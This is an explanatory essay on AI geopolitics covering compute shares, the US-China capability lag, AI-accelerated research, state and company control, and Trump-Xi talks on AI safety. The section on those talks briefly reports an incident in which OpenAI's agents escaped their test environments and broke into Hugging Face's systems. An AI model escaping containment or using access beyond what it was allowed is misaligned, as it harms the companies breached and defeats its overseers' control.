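Governments control access to nearly every part of the AI value chain that takes years to replace, while companies usually decide who may use a model. The EU's greatest power to deny other countries technology lies in export controls on ASML's chipmaking machines, but the European Commission has little say over them. China is much better at replacing American models than American chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

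### Who has the compute?

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records give a good idea of where they go. Epoch AI combined these records with estimates of Chinese production to work out each country's share of the compute delivered since 2022. Its earlier estimate, *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, compared the performance of known computer clusters in May 2025. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG, draws on Epoch and the US Federal Reserve and adds a figure for the EU. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects shares for 2031, based on who owns the chips and how much power they use.

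| Estimate | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters in May 2025 | About 75 per cent | 15 per cent | Not given |
| MUFG, 2025–26 | About 75 per cent | 15 per cent | Under 5 per cent (EU) |
| Epoch AI, chips delivered since 2022 | 72 per cent | About 10 per cent | Not given |
| Europe 2031, projection for 2031 | About 69 per cent | About 15 per cent | About 5 per cent |

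The Taiwanese site Yam News reports that the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It adds that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, because many of its chips are less powerful. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

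Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than one site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. They blame slow construction more than expensive electricity. Germany comes last in their ranking of countries for data centres because projects there take the longest. The United States ranks first, but a year's delay would move it to fifth.

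Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. These shares don't show who uses the chips, because most frontier developers do not own the ones they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out. A developer such as Anthropic therefore depends on other American companies for the compute to build its models.

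### How far behind are the others?

American developers lead Chinese ones by six to nine months, according to Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Epoch measures the lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In early 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

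Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index can only compare models that outsiders can test. The real lag is longer than the measured one if American developers keep better models to themselves for longer than Chinese developers do, or if Chinese developers train their models specifically to do well on the tests.

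Estimates for Europe are scarcer, and training compute allows only a rough comparison. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train Astra, the highest figure for any model, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. Mistral trained its Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips would need about 25 years to perform the number of operations used to train Astra.

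That comparison exaggerates the obstacle, because a leading model doesn't always need so much. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The 13,800 Nvidia chips that Mistral is buying for its data centre near Paris could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months, even if they were no faster than H100s. A Chinese developer with 30,000 H100s could do it in a little over three months. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 30,000 is 1.5 per cent of that.

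Most rivals therefore lag for reasons other than the final training run. Developers also need compute for the many experiments before that run and for serving customers afterwards. They must also know which methods work, and Kaplan considers better algorithms the main source of recent progress.

### What a compute gap is worth

Better algorithms let a rival do more with the same chips. Suppose a leader trains a model today with an amount of compute C, and a rival has only C/R. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, after t years the same result needs only C/g^t. The rival can reach today's level when g^t equals R, which gives

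t = ln R / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests on a common scale and estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, compared with close to threefold in a 2024 Epoch estimate. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. But individual developers train the models, and Parrack thinks one leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

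| Compute ratio (R) | What it could represent | Lag if g = 6 | Lag if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | A leading American developer and a Chinese one | 8 months | 14 months |
| 7 | The United States and China, by Epoch's shares since 2022 | 13 months | 21 months |
| 10 | A round figure for comparison | 15 months | 25 months |
| 15 | The United States and the EU, by MUFG's shares | 18 months | 30 months |

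Doubling R, the size of the gap, adds only about five months to the result when g is 6, so it makes little difference whether the American advantage over China is seven to one or nine to one. Uncertainty about g matters more, because it can add ten months.

The formula assumes that the rival gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. This was more realistic when developers published their methods. If American developers keep their improvements secret, a rival has to rediscover them, which takes longer. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, and that both developers spend the same share of their compute on training. Because it holds the rival's compute fixed, it overstates the lag. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the rival's compute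 grew at that rate, R = 10 and g = 6 would give a lag of 10 months instead of 15.

A rival that reaches today's level in ten months will still be ten months behind if both developers improve at the same rate and the compute ratio stays the same. That lag could matter a great deal to a military planner if the next model can break into networks that the last one could not. But a hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes may find a model from last winter adequate.

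### Can a small lead grow?

A constant lag would start to grow if AI sped up the leader's research more than its rivals'. The best evidence on this comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as in that earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

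Both numbers are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

How faster progress affects a developer's lead depends on whether its rivals also speed up. For example, an American developer might start seven months ahead of a Chinese rival at the old pace, then improve 1.9 times as fast for a year. If the rival keeps to the old pace, the lead grows to almost 18 months of old-pace progress. If the rival speeds up just as much, the difference in capability stays the same, but the rival now needs less than four months to cover it.

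A rival with fewer chips would probably speed up less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI agents. If AI doubled a developer's labour and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.46 times as fast. If the developer also doubled its research compute, progress would be twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had every reason to add compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that AI itself then accounts for less than half of the speed-up. By the same formula, an American developer with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's research compute and equal labour would progress about 1.8 times as fast. Parrack's estimate is 1.9.

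OpenAI's published data on pretraining loss also suggest faster progress. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs or better data could also explain this, so it doesn't show that AI researchers caused the change.

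A growing lead is therefore plausible, but it lasts only if the leader can keep its methods secret. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or copy the algorithms overnight, and doubts that developers can protect themselves against a foreign state without help. Theft would give a rival the leader's automated researchers as well as its latest product, though the rival would have fewer chips to run them on.

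### States or companies?

Governments find it easier to stop a developer than to direct one. The Commerce Department could force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it could not have built either model itself. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A government can punish a company for such a refusal, but it still needs the company's engineers to build the next model.

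The US president has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government make companies fill its orders first. The Chinese government has more ways to direct companies. Its National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and in 2020 regulators stopped a record share sale by Ant Group, a financial company, two days before trading was due to start. The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer and restrict its model in Europe, but it can't make an American company offer Europeans a model, which is why the EU had to wait until September for Mythos.

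Companies also have the advantage of knowing what they have built. The public knows about one of OpenAI's internal models because OpenAI chose to include it in published loss data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, and promises independent evaluators about the same access as the company's own risk teams. Such access would help governments notice a dangerous model sooner, provided the evaluators may report what they find. After METR's visit, Anthropic decided what METR could publish, but METR could still disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that in July Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

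Companies are also proposing to set the pace of development themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures, but notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to write code or solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore respect the limit and still make its model much more capable.

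Rivalry between companies also weakens the American position. If five American developers split their country's 72 per cent of the world's compute equally, each would have about 14 per cent. If the Chinese government pooled all of China's 10 per cent in one project, each American developer would have only 1.4 times as much compute as that project. By the formula above, with g at 6, that gives a lead of less than three months. Pooling would require Chinese companies to stop serving customers, but a government that expected a decisive military advantage might accept that.

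The American government can deny others chips and models, but private companies control development and decide most of what outsiders learn about it. In China, the state has a larger share of control. European governments can deny the world's chipmakers an essential machine and set rules for their own market, but they have little authority over the developers of the best models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

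American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety at two of their meetings in the autumn of 2026. On 26 September, after a three-day summit in Washington, their governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Parrack recounts one AI-related incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, not an attack.

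The channel lets officials talk about an incident, but it does not limit what either country's developers may build. Trump and Xi moved slightly closer to such limits when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both of them thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He also said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulations to control superintelligence. The two leaders have so far expressed interest in guardrails without setting a definition, an inspector or a deadline.

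Chips and minerals remained in dispute. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the trade truce, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

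### Does dependence restrain the race?

Some people expect mutual dependence to keep all three powers cautious. A Chinese ban on rare earth exports would hurt American carmakers, but it would also invite an American ban on exports of chips and design software. Cutting off European customers would encourage the Dutch government to use ASML's machines as a bargaining tool against the United States. The truce of October 2025 supports this view, since the United States and China each suspended measures that were hurting the other.

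Mutual dependence protects less against confrontation when it is unequal. Epoch used input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, to model a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade. It estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in chip supplies as the United States. American officials may therefore think that their country could withstand a confrontation that China could not. Dependence also restrains a government only while it lasts. A government has a reason to use a chokepoint early if it expects to lose it, and to prepare if it expects to be cut off.

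Dependence could speed up the race through those preparations. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe the process with a causal diagram. A shortage of accelerators or electricity leads a government to invest in more capacity. That capacity allows growth, which creates the next shortage. Once officials judge their progress mainly against a rival's, they may also try to damage what the rival needs, such as accelerators, water, datasets and skilled workers. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example. Their model has no numerical estimates, so it shows how an arms race could start but not how likely one is.

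So far, dependence seems to have restrained trade measures more than AI development. It led Washington and Beijing to suspend export rules, but developers in both countries kept training larger models, and both governments kept paying for substitutes.

Parrack argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China, even if China did not agree to do the same. If China had one unit of compute and spent half of it on research, and the United States had nine units, an American developer could match that research with half a unit. The United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times what China had left. If four American developers each did this, the country would still have 14 times as much as China. The argument depends on export controls that maintain the compute gap and on security that prevents the theft of model weights. It also depends on several competing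 American companies accepting the same limit, which no American law currently requires.

European governments have no part in the safety channel or the talks on guardrails, but an American limit on research would also determine when Europeans got their next model.
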